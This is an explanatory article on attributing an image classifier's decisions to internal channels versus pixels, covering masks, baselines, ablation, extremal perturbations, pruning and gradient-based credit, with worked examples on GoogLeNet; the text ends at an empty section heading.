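# Attributing an image model's decision to its internal features instead of to pixels

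## What is the difference between attributing a decision to pixels and to features?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "labrador retriever" or "tabby cat". Attribution can assign a share of one of those scores to each pixel or region of the photograph. It can also assign the shares to the activations of a layer inside the network, which are the numbers that the layer computes on the way from the photograph to the score.

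The choice matters because one patch of an image can have several properties at once. In a photograph of a labrador, the shape of a floppy ear and its fur occupy the same pixels, so an attribution map that highlights the ear doesn't show which of the two contributed to the "labrador retriever" classification. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe the same ambiguity in an image of a woodpecker classified as "Northern Flicker". Their pixel map put most weight on the head, especially a black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. When they divided the same prediction among the network's internal detectors, the most relevant property was a dotted texture on the bird's torso.

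### The activation block

The worked example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Interpretability researchers kept returning to this old network because, as Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) remark in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, its units seem unusually meaningful. For the same reason, results from it may not carry over to other networks. GoogLeNet's input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 50,176 in total, each with a red, a green and a blue value.

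Most of the network consists of convolutional layers. Each holds a set of small filters, which are grids of learned weights. At every position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the input values they cover, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero to get one activation. Because the same filter runs at every position, a filter that responds to floppy ears responds to them wherever they appear in the image. A channel is one such detector, with one activation per position. The activations from all the channels stack into a block with height, width and channel axes.

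GoogLeNet's layer inception4d, about two thirds of the way up the network, produces a 14 by 14 grid with 528 channels, or 103,488 activations. It records position less finely than the photograph but has more numbers to describe what is at each position. The photograph has three numbers at each of 50,176 positions, while inception4d has 528 at each of 196. Olah and colleagues' pictures suggest that one of those 528 numbers is high where there is a floppy ear and another is high where there is fur. Both would then be high at the grid cell over the labrador's ear.

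Between the photograph and inception4d the network halves the resolution four times, so neighbouring cells of the grid lie 16 pixels apart in the photograph. It is tempting to conclude that each cell summarises its own tile of 16 by 16 pixels, but the region that can influence an activation, its receptive field, is much larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width. Start with 1, and for every layer on the way up add (*k* − 1) × *S*, where *k* is the width of that layer's filter and *S* is the product of the step sizes of all the layers below it. With GoogLeNet's published dimensions, along the path with the widest filters, this comes to

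1 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 64 + 16 + 256 = 363 pixels.

That is wider than the photograph. An activation near the middle of the grid can therefore depend on every pixel in the image. Not all of them count equally, though. More routes lead to the activation from the centre of its field than from the edge, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that the influence falls off in a bell curve whose width, as a share of the full receptive field, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for a network of *n* layers. A cell's place on the grid is a usable but blurry guide to a place in the photograph. (Szegedy and colleagues use "receptive field" in another sense, for the 224 by 224 input as a whole.)

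### Masks, baselines and ablation

A mask is a set of multipliers, usually between 0 and 1, that fix how much of each part survives. In a pixel mask every pixel *u* has a multiplier *m*(*u*), and the altered image has at that pixel the value

*m*(*u*) · *x*(*u*) + (1 − *m*(*u*)) · *b*(*u*),

where *x* is the original image and *b* is the baseline, the reference input that stands for absence. Some baseline is unavoidable, since a network with 50,176 input pixels has no way of receiving fewer. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered a constant colour, random noise and blur; with blur, the mask sets how strongly each place is smeared. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) ties this choice to the question of what it means for part of an input to be missing. The answer can matter a good deal. If the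 dog is a black labrador and the baseline is black, replacing its darkest pixels changes almost nothing, and the fur will look irrelevant whatever the network does with it.

An activation mask applies the same idea to the block. The most common form is the channel mask, which has one multiplier per channel. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) used one on inception4d in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. It has 528 multipliers, and each scales all 196 activations of its channel before the rest of the network computes the score.

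A pixel mask over the labrador's ear either keeps both the ear's shape and its fur or removes both. A channel mask can keep the shape and remove the fur by multiplying the floppy-ear channel by 1 and the fur channel by 0. This works only if the trained network has separate channels for the two, which has to be checked. However, a channel mask with a single multiplier for the fur channel can't remove fur from the ear alone, because it removes fur from the whole dog, including the flank and tail.

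Ablation means setting an activation, or a whole channel, to zero or another reference value and measuring how the output changes. A multiplier of 0 is an ablation with zero as its baseline. Zero is a normal activation value in GoogLeNet, because every convolution replaces negative sums with zero, and a detector outputs zero at any position where it finds nothing. But setting hundreds of channels to zero in all 196 positions at once may produce a block that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the later layers received in training. A fall in the score may then reflect the strangeness of the block more than the loss of the information.

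Most of the careful work on this problem concerns language models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares replacing a component's output with zeros to replacing it with its average over a reference set of inputs, which is called mean ablation. A reduced model needed more of its components to keep performing well with zeros than with averages, as one would expect if the zeros themselves disturbed later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Any further loss from using zeros or averages comes from the replacement value and is not evidence of the component's importance.

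### Preservation and deletion

There are two ways to test whether a part matters. Preservation keeps only that part and checks whether the output stays high, while deletion removes only that part and checks whether the output falls. Fong and Vedaldi framed both as searches, one for the smallest region that keeps the score high when only that region is kept, and the other for the smallest region that lowers the score when removed.

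The two tests can disagree. Suppose both of the labrador's ears are visible and either is enough for the classifier. The smallest preserved region then covers one ear, while the smallest deleted region has to cover both. Someone who blurred only one ear would wrongly conclude that ears are irrelevant. Images with such spare evidence may not be typical. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally marked fewer pixels than preservation, because destroying the evidence for a class is easier than maintaining it.

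Both tests can also be applied to channels, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used a VGG-16 that classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene and had 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. They ranked these channels by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to recognize a given scene. Then they set groups of channels to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network still distinguished that scene from all the others. Guessing scores 50% on this task.

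| Channels set to zero | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting the 20 channels leaves the network close to guessing, while preserving only those 20 in that layer lets it do nearly as well as before. These results are averages over many photographs of one class, so they do not establish which channels determined the network's decision on any single photograph.

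When Bau and colleagues removed the same 20 channels, accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would have dismissed those channels. A channel's importance always depends on the output chosen for measurement. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had made a similar point in a dispute over whether single units are worth studying. The paper found that a unit's selectivity for one class predicted its importance reasonably well when importance was measured by accuracy on specific classes, whereas an earlier ablation experiment had suggested that such selective units may even harm a network's performance.

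### Slicing the block

Suppose a method has given each of the 103,488 activations its share in the score for "labrador retriever". Nobody can read that many numbers, so we add them up, and which information is kept depends on whether we sum over channels or over grid cells. Here are made-up shares for two grid cells and two channels.

| | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Total for the position |
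|---|---|---|---|
| Cell over the ear | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cell over the flank | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for the channel | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Adding the attributions across channels gives one total per position. For inception4d, this produces a map of 196 values that can be laid over the photograph like a pixel map. In the example, the ear region has a higher total than the flank, but the map combines shape and fur, as a pixel map would. Using activations is therefore not enough to separate properties that occur at the same position.

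Adding across the positions gives one total per channel, a list of 528. This list separates ear shape from fur, which have equal totals, but it no longer contains any locations. Even both sets of totals together are not enough to recover the four inner numbers. Shares of 2 and 2 over the ear and 1 and 1 over the flank would produce the same totals, but in that network the ear detector would draw some of its support from a patch of flank.

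Attributing a decision to single units, each being one channel at one position, avoids this loss but produces too much to read. Olah and colleagues consider tens of thousands of units far too much information. They find that even hundreds of channels can overwhelm a reader, and that auditing the long tail of channels that each shift the output slightly takes hours. They instead computed a small number of groups separately for each image, combining positions and channels.

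All of these sums also assume that the shares are additive. If the network raises the score only when it detects both an ear and fur, the sum of the effects of ablating each alone will misstate the effect of ablating both.

### Two meanings of "feature attribution"

The word "feature" has two meanings in this field. In much of machine learning, it means an input variable. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a survey, follows that usage and applies "feature attribution" to scores for pixels in an image or tokens (words and pieces of words) in a text. It uses "component attribution" for scores given to internal parts such as neurons, layers or attention heads, and attribution to channels belongs in that category. Researchers who study the inside of networks also use "feature" for what internal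 units respond to, and Olah and colleagues call pictures of this "feature visualization". Despite the similar names, "feature visualization" therefore concerns a network's internal units, while the survey's "feature attribution" concerns its inputs.

Below, "feature" means a property of the image that the network represents internally, not a pixel. A feature does not have to correspond to a single channel. Olah and colleagues found several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. A network can also spread one feature over a combination of channels.

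Pixel and component attribution differ far more in what they score than in how they calculate the score. Zhang and colleagues show that both use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and that both have versions with learned masks. Much of what researchers know about how pixel attribution fails is therefore relevant to channels too.

### The price of an internal explanation

A reader can look at the part of a photograph that a pixel mask leaves visible and recognise an ear, even if the mask doesn't show what about the ear counted. With a channel mask, the result is an arbitrary index, and a reader learns nothing from "channel 312 mattered" until someone has established what channel 312 detects. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that a list of important channels from their own method is not an explanation that people can use. For one of their images, the smallest set that kept the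 class score at its original level contained 25 of the layer's 528 channels, which is a short list for that layer but still leaves 25 channels to interpret.

Someone has to work out separately what a channel means, usually by generating or selecting images that activate it strongly. Achtibat and colleagues concluded that channel 274 in one layer of a VGG-16 encodes "fur" after looking at the image segments in which that channel contributed most to the class "dog". For the woodpecker, they acknowledge that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" rest on their subjective understanding of the examples. An explanation by channels can therefore be wrong because a channel is mislabelled, an error that a pixel mask avoids because it doesn't name features. If channel 312 responds to any dark drooping shape, and someone has labelled it "floppy ear" after looking at a dozen dogs, then "the ear mattered"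 misdescribes the decision even though the channel's share in the score is correct.

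## How does a pixel mask find the evidence, and what does it miss?

A pixel mask needs no such labels, but finding the right mask is hard. If a mask either keeps or blurs each of GoogLeNet's 50,176 input pixels, the number of possible masks has more than 15,000 digits. Older methods covered one fixed patch at a time and recorded how far the score fell. This misses evidence that appears twice, such as the labrador's two ears.

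### Searching with gradients

Fong and Vedaldi replaced these fixed patches with an optimisation over the whole mask. In the preservation version, the aim is to find the mask *m* that gives the highest value of

Φ(*m* ⊗ *x*) − *λ* · size(*m*) − *β* · roughness(*m*).

Here *x* is the photograph, *m* ⊗ *x* is that photograph blurred wherever the mask is low, and Φ is the network's score for the class. A mask's size is the sum of its values, and its roughness grows with the differences between neighbouring values. The researcher chooses the weights *λ* and *β*. The deletion version works the same way, but aims to lower the class score.

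A program starts from an initial mask and computes the score of the masked photograph. It then computes a gradient, which is how much the whole expression would change if a mask value rose slightly, calculated separately for each value. It shifts every value a little in the direction that improves the expression, then repeats these steps with the new mask. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 of these rounds for each photograph.

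The repetition matters because a single gradient describes only tiny changes to the image. The paper's example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every photograph, so it can't show which pixels mattered in a particular one.

Anyone can test a finished mask by editing the photograph. For an image of a truck, an older method had highlighted the rear bumper, while the learned mask highlighted the upper half of the vehicle. Blurring a box over the bumper raised the network's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not evidence for the class. Blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered the probability sharply. Fong and Vedaldi also applied their masks to 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes, and the masks marked the eyes as more important than the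 feet in every class.

### Why the mask has to be smooth

The roughness penalty is there to keep the search from finding adversarial patterns, which are changes to an image that alter a network's output drastically but mean nothing to a person. Without the penalty, the mask that changes the score most may be one of these patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it failed to delete a pole as it should have and instead added sharp artefacts to the sky. Both masks stopped the network from recognising the image but didn't show which part of the original photograph the network had used.

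Fong and Vedaldi made such patterns harder to produce. They computed the mask on a coarse 28 by 28 grid, enlarged it eightfold, and penalised differences between neighbouring values. They also shifted the image by a few random pixels in each round so that the mask couldn't depend on exact alignment. They preferred blur to noise or a constant colour, because those two create sharp contrasts more easily.

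To check the result, they smoothed the masks further, turned them into plain black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs with all three kinds of fill. The scores still fell quickly, so the masks' effect didn't depend on fine detail or on the blur used in the search. This is good evidence that the swirls weren't responsible, although a smooth mask's effect could still come from some coarser quirk of the network.

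### Fixing the area

Fong and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a mask's score, size and roughness are "not commensurate", so combining the score with penalties for size and roughness gives a total with no clear meaning. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one mask keeps 10% of the photograph and scores 12, while another keeps 20% and scores 14. If the penalty subtracts 0.1 for each percentage point kept, the totals are 11 and 12, and the larger mask wins. If it subtracts 0.3, the totals are 9 and 8, and the smaller mask wins. The mask presented as the evidence therefore depends on the size of the penalty, but nothing about the network or the photograph determines what that penalty should be.

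Their alternative, extremal perturbations, takes size out of the bargain. The researcher fixes the area *a*, say 10% of the image, and the search looks only for the mask of that area with the highest score. This needs a way of holding a mask to its area while gradients are changing its values. Fong and colleagues sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and compare them with the list that a perfect mask would give, which is all zeros followed by the right number of ones:

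*R*ₐ(*m*) = ‖sort(*m*) − *r*ₐ‖².

For an image of five pixels and an area of 40%, the target list *r*ₐ is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the values 0.9, 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.1 becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1) after sorting, and its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. A uniformly grey mask with 0.4 everywhere adds up to 2, as the target list does, but its loss is 1.2. The loss therefore pushes the mask towards the right area and towards pixel values close to 0 or 1. The loss needs a weight, but Fong and colleagues make that weight as large as is numerically possible, so the area is almost exact and the weight has little influence on which mask is chosen.

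They get smoothness from the way they build the mask, without a penalty. Ordinary smoothing averages each value with its neighbours, which would turn a small region of ones into a grey smudge. Instead, each pixel takes the largest value it can get from the pixels around it, after multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with distance. The factor is 1 at distance zero, so a pixel set to 1 stays at 1, and Fong and colleagues prove that the finished mask can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the factor does. (In practice they use a softened maximum, because a strict one passes gradients to very few pixels.)

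The last step is to repeat the search for several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and report the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen score:

*a*\* = min{*a* : Φ(*m*ₐ ⊗ *x*) ≥ Φ₀}.

Fong and colleagues usually set Φ₀ to the score of the untouched photograph. An image can reach that score even with most of it blurred. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole.

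They take *a*\* to mean that no smaller mask, of any shape the method allows, reaches the score. This follows from the definition if the search finds the best mask for every area. But gradient descent can get stuck at a mask that is better only than similar masks. The search also tries only six areas, so a reported 20% means only that 10%, the next smaller area tried, was too little.

### How well the masks did

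The 2019 benchmark results were good but not clearly better than those of methods that need less computation. In the pointing game, an attribution method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of the target class. Extremal masks have no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different areas and smoothed the sum. They compared the result with other methods, including Grad-CAM, which combines the channels of a late layer into a coarse map. The figures below are for 4,952 test photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection and two networks that were standard at the time.

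| Where the method points | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the photograph | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Highest point of Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Highest point of the summed extremal masks | 88.0% | 88.9% |

On the larger COCO collection, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher with both networks. The pointing game is also a doubtful test of an explanation, because a map scores by finding the object whether or not the network used the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a map that correctly highlights the water counts as a miss. Fong and Vedaldi had already said in 2017 that they didn't expect their masks to excel at the game, since the masks were meant to find the smallest decisive part, or a misleading association.

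Fong and colleagues also tested whether showing more of the evidence always raises the score. For 98.45% of the photographs in the ImageNet validation set, the score never fell as the area grew towards *a*\*. They conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence steadily. The percentage probably makes that conclusion look better supported than it is. If they used the same six areas as in their other experiments, a photograph whose *a*\* is 5% or 10% has at most one smaller area, which leaves nothing to compare, so it counts towards the 98.45% automatically.

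### One search for all areas

The 2019 method searches for a mask of each area separately, so masks of different areas can highlight different parts of the image. The 5% mask may show a dog's nose and the 10% mask its paws. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, remove this inconsistency by training a second, small network to draw the mask. The network takes a pixel's position and the desired mask area as input and outputs the mask value at that pixel. A network like this, which stores an image as a function of its coordinates, is called an implicit neural representation. They train it on random areas between 2.5% and 20%, using the same sorted area loss as before. Because one smooth function produces the masks for all areas, the mask changes gradually as the area increases.

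Training takes about three minutes per photograph on a fast graphics card. On 752 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines, 68% of the average mask lay inside the object, compared with 63% for the original method. The two methods didn't differ significantly on PASCAL VOC. Byra and Skibbe acknowledge that their method trains a second black box to explain the first.

They also found that the mask isn't unique. When they restarted training from different random weights, some photographs produced equally plausible masks that didn't overlap at all. They then searched for more masks by penalizing overlap with those already found. For an image of a boat, the successive masks covered different parts of the boat and then the water and the sky. So a small mask shows that its region is enough to produce the score, but not that the network ignored the rest of the image.

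### What to put in the hole

A masked photograph is unlike the images the network was trained on, whatever baseline replaces the hidden pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that hiding a small part of an image, no matter which part, made convolutional networks output the wrong class. The networks seemed to base the prediction more on the pattern of the masking than on the visible pixels.

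The damage also affects any explanation method that hides regions. LIME, for example, removes many different combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. In the same experiments, its explanations became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that this may happen because the network's edge detectors respond strongly where the visible image stops abruptly and zeros begin, creating a border that isn't in the scene.

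Blur avoids the hard border, but it removes detail and leaves the broad colours, so a blurred lawn is still a green area. If the mask shows only the labrador's head, the green may still contribute to the score and make the head appear sufficient on its own.

### Switching off activations instead

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, try to avoid using a fill. Their method carries the pixel mask through the network and, at each layer, sets to zero the activations that correspond to the hidden part of the photograph. ConvAD, their version for convolutional networks, works on a trained network without further training. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* had already proposed masking every layer to imitate a network running on an irregularly shaped image.

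The difficulty is that the mask belongs to the photograph, while each layer has its own grid. ConvAD therefore updates the mask whenever the network performs a convolution. If the layer's filters are 3 by 3, ConvAD slides another 3 by 3 filter over the mask, with all nine weights equal to 1/9. The result at each position is the average of the mask values under the filter, which is the visible fraction of that window. The new mask is 1 where this fraction exceeds a threshold *τ* and 0 elsewhere:

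*M*′(*a*, *b*) = 1 if the visible fraction at (*a*, *b*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

ConvAD then multiplies the activations of every channel at that position by the new mask and passes the mask to the next layer. If three of the nine positions under the filter are visible, the fraction is 1/3, so ConvAD keeps the activations when *τ* is 0 and sets them to zero when *τ* is 0.5. When nothing is hidden, every fraction is 1 and every activation is kept. Chanchal and colleagues use this to prove that the altered network gives exactly the same outputs as the original for a complete photograph.

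Leakage occurs when a filter's window covers both visible and hidden pixels. The filter adds the two kinds of input into one number, and they can't be separated afterwards. A high threshold discards visible evidence near the border, while a low one lets hidden pixels through. Scattered masks make the problem worse because nearly every window contains both kinds of pixels.

Chanchal and colleagues set *τ* to 0, the most permissive choice, in all their experiments. In their printed algorithm, the first convolution runs on the original photograph before masking starts, so hidden pixels near the mask's border still influence the result. A threshold of 0 also lets the active area grow by one position in every direction at each 3 by 3 convolution. Deep in a network, where receptive fields can be wider than the photograph, a position near the middle of the grid stays on if even one pixel is visible,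 so most of the switching off must happen in the early layers.

The experiments used three networks (ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2) and 150 photographs sampled from each of four collections. An existing tool, ReX, produced the explanations. It ranks the pixels by their responsibility for the classification, then collects them from the top until the network returns the original class with a required confidence. ReX did this once with ConvAD and once with each of four ordinary fill values (the minimum, the maximum, zero and the average).

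To compare the explanations, Chanchal and colleagues cut out the selected pixels and pasted them onto 100 new backgrounds. They measured an explanation's robustness as the share of backgrounds on which the network still recognised the original class. On plain-coloured backgrounds, ConvAD's explanations were the best or close to the best for every network and collection, with improvements of up to 62.5%. No ordinary fill value consistently came second, which supports the complaint that choosing one is guesswork. Robustness was much lower when the backgrounds were photographs of other classes. Even at the strictest confidence level, the network recognised the original class on only about 20% of them.

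These results are hard to interpret because ConvAD's explanations are also larger. They were larger than those from the best-performing fill value in 71 of the 72 combinations of network, collection and confidence level. For RegNetY-12GF on Caltech-256, at the strictest level, they covered 26% of the image on average, while explanations from the four fill values covered between 6% and 8%. A larger part of an object is easier to recognise on a new background, and the comparison matched the explanations on confidence but not on size.

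However, ConvAD's explanations may be larger because those found with ordinary fills are too small. In a photograph of an ibex, the explanations from ordinary fills were small patches of background with almost no ibex, whereas ConvAD's contained the head and horns. If a few patches of background are enough for the model to answer "ibex", the fill is probably supplying some of the evidence. Comparing explanations of equal size would help to tell these readings apart.

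ConvAD works on activations and changes how the network handles missing pixels, but its explanations are still sets of pixels. It switches all the channels at each position on or off together, so it can't keep the shape of the labrador's ear while removing the fur.

### Do the maps follow the network or the picture?

Even with careful handling of missing pixels, a map may not reflect what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* (the "features" in the title are pixels). They made three versions of the training data from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, and trained small convolutional networks on each. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each carried it, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

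The networks learned to use the watermark as a clue when it was informative. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat. For networks trained with the informative watermark, accuracy fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer went with dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 89% on every test set.

A useful attribution method should therefore put far more weight on the watermark in the first group of networks. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means that watermarked pixels are as important as the average pixel. The table shows their results on cat photographs with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

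| Training photographs | Test photograph with watermark | Same photograph without |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Simple edge filter, no network involved | 1.79 | 1.07 |

The five methods in the study assigned the watermark nearly as much importance when it had been uninformative during training as when it had been informative. They assigned it the most importance for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained 2% to 3%.

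Another experiment used the same pictures but reversed the brightness encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. Networks trained on the reversed encoding were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. An explanation of what a network has learned about cats and dogs shouldn't depend on how brightness is encoded.

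The networks trained without watermarks became less accurate on photographs that had them, so the watermark did influence their outputs, and a map that marks it isn't necessarily wrong. The comparison between the informative and the uninformative watermark is stronger evidence against the methods, because the networks demonstrably used the same pixels in different ways and the maps barely differed. The study covered only small networks with three convolutional layers and the default settings of each method.

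It also covers only methods that work backwards from the score to the pixels: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. It doesn't test optimised masks, which there is some reason to expect would do better. These masks are chosen for their effect on the score, and when Fong and colleagues replaced the weights of a VGG16 with random numbers, layer by layer, their masks changed markedly. But they showed this on examples, and reacting to random weights is much easier than distinguishing two trained networks that use a watermark differently.

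### One region, several properties

Even a mask that passed such a test would only show where the evidence is. Fong and Vedaldi's mask for a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" selected a spoon rather than the jar full of sauce. They edited the image by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They suggested that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they checked. That could explain how the network came to associate spoons with the class, but not whether it responded to the spoon's outline, its metallic shine or the sauce on it, because blurring the spoon removes all three together.

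Byra and Skibbe's photograph of a boat raises the same difficulty. Their fifth mask selected the sky and the water together, and they suggest that the network may compare the two. But the mask would look the same if the network instead responded to each separately, or to a large area of blue.

Answering such questions with pixels requires more specific edits, such as changing the water's colour while keeping its ripples. Each edit tests a property that someone has already thought of, and the network may divide the scene up differently. A channel mask has the advantage of starting from the network's own detectors.

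## How are masks and credit scores applied to convolutional activations?

A convolutional network can be split at any layer. The layers up to that point turn the photograph into a block of activations *a*, and the remaining layers turn *a* into a class score *F*(*a*). To explain a decision in terms of channels, a researcher keeps the photograph fixed and studies how *F* responds to changes in *a*. The researcher can search for a mask that keeps the score high, or use gradients to calculate each activation's share of the score directly.

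### Searching for the smallest set of channels

Fong and colleagues adapted their extremal perturbations to channels by looking for the mask *m* with the highest value of

*F*(*m* ⊗ *a*) − *λ* · *R*ₙ(*m*).

Here *m* holds one multiplier per channel, and *m* ⊗ *a* scales every activation of channel *k* by *m*ₖ. The penalty *R*ₙ is the sorted loss from the pixel version, with a number of channels *n* in place of the area. The method drops the smoothness requirement because the order of channels is arbitrary. This removes its main defence against adversarial patterns, but 528 channel multipliers probably leave less room for such patterns than 50,176 pixels do.

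For GoogLeNet's inception4d, Fong and colleagues ran 300 rounds of optimisation per mask. They raised *λ* from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150 rounds and then held it constant, so the score has most influence early on and the multipliers end up close to 0 or 1. They repeated the search for 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, and reported the smallest size that kept the score at its original level:

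*n*\* = min{*n* : *F*(*m*ₙ ⊗ *a*) ≥ *F*(*a*)}.

In the example with 25 channels, the next smaller size tested was 20, so the true minimum is between 21 and 25 if the search found the best mask of each size.

The value of *n*\* varies widely between photographs, from 1 to 100 across the 42 whose channel masks Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi show in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*. A single channel was enough for at least 17 of them, but the threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. It applies to the raw score of one class, before the network converts the scores to probabilities, so another class may score higher still. Setting the other 527 channels to zero also removes any that were lowering the score.

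A more awkward problem is that the class names printed beside these 42 masks don't match the photographs. The caption describes the first picture as a snake, and the same document elsewhere labels the first validation photograph "sea snake", but the name beside its channel mask is "chain mail". If only the printed names are wrong, the counts are still valid. If the search used those classes too, it was preserving the score of a class that isn't in the picture, which probably starts low and is easy to match with one channel. Until someone reruns the search, the one-channel masks are weak evidence that a single detector can be enough for a decision.

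Fong and colleagues multiply the activations by the mask and sum the result across channels to get a map they can lay over the photograph. The map shows where the selected channels are active, which may include places where their activity did not contribute to the score. They also use feature inversion to generate an image from the masked activations.

To find the most important channel for each class, Fong and colleagues averaged the optimal masks of all the class's validation photographs and took the channel with the highest average. The two channels they show look highly specific to their classes. But an average doesn't show how channels work together. If a floppy-ear channel and a fur channel both average 0.5, half the photographs might depend on ears and half on fur, or either channel might be enough in every photograph and the search kept one arbitrarily.

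### Pruning the network for one photograph

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, mask single activations, each being one channel at one position, and do so throughout the network. Pruning normally means deleting parts of a network permanently to make it smaller. Here it means finding the parts that the network can do without for one photograph. Khakzar and colleagues look for a list *M* of zeros and ones, with at most *K* ones, that minimises

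|score with mask *M* − original score|.

Here, a mask that doubles the score is as bad as one that reduces it to zero, whereas the channel search rewards any mask that raises the score.

There are too many possible sets of activations to test them all, so Khakzar and colleagues judge each activation separately, as if its importance didn't depend on which others remain. They estimate the effect of removing an activation as the absolute value of the activation times its gradient. One backward pass gives all the gradients, and the program then sets the activations with the lowest estimates to zero.

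They tested this on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Removing about half of the activations didn't change the output, probably because many of them were already zero. Removing 70% changed the output by 15% on average, and removing more than 80% changed it a lot.

Khakzar and colleagues mainly use pruning to improve pixel maps. A gradient map of the full network highlights many background areas, and the pruned network's map is much cleaner. They can also take the pruned network's gradients at an intermediate layer and sum their absolute values across channels. This gives one number per position, so it no longer separates features such as ear shape and fur.

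Khakzar and colleagues checked the maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from the training photographs and retraining the network. If its accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels held information that the network needed. On two datasets, the intermediate-layer map did better than Grad-CAM, but the finer pixel map didn't. They suspect the pixel map is so grainy that parts of the object survive the deletion. The intermediate-layer map may therefore have done better because it is smoother, not because it selects better evidence.

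*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) raises a more basic objection to pruning, which is that a pruned network can give the original output without using the neurons that produced it in the full network. The paper shows this with an algorithm that deliberately selects irrelevant neurons and still meets the pruning objective. The same objection applies to channel masks, because a mask that reaches the score shows only that its channels are sufficient. The paper instead selects neurons by their contribution to the output.

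### Gradient times activation

The simplest measure of contribution is the quantity that Khakzar and colleagues use for sorting, with its sign kept:

*a*ₖ · ∂*F*/∂*a*ₖ.

The gradient ∂*F*/∂*a*ₖ is the rate at which the score changes as activation *k* increases. If the rest of the network were linear, multiplying this rate by the activation would give exactly how much the score would fall if the activation were set to zero. For a whole channel, the researcher adds up these products over all positions.

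If the mask search starts with every multiplier at 1, the gradient of the model's score with respect to a channel's multiplier equals that channel's gradient times activation. Gradient times activation therefore also gives the contribution of the model's score to the direction of the search's first step. The search then recomputes the gradient as the mask changes, whereas gradient times activation is computed only once.

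A single gradient can be badly misleading in a network that isn't linear. If a score stays at zero until an activation exceeds 1 and then rises one for one, an activation of 1.1 produces a score of 0.1, but gradient times activation gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, eleven times the score. The opposite error occurs when a score has stopped rising, which is called saturation. The gradient is then zero, so the activation gets no credit even if the score depended on it to reach that level.

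### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

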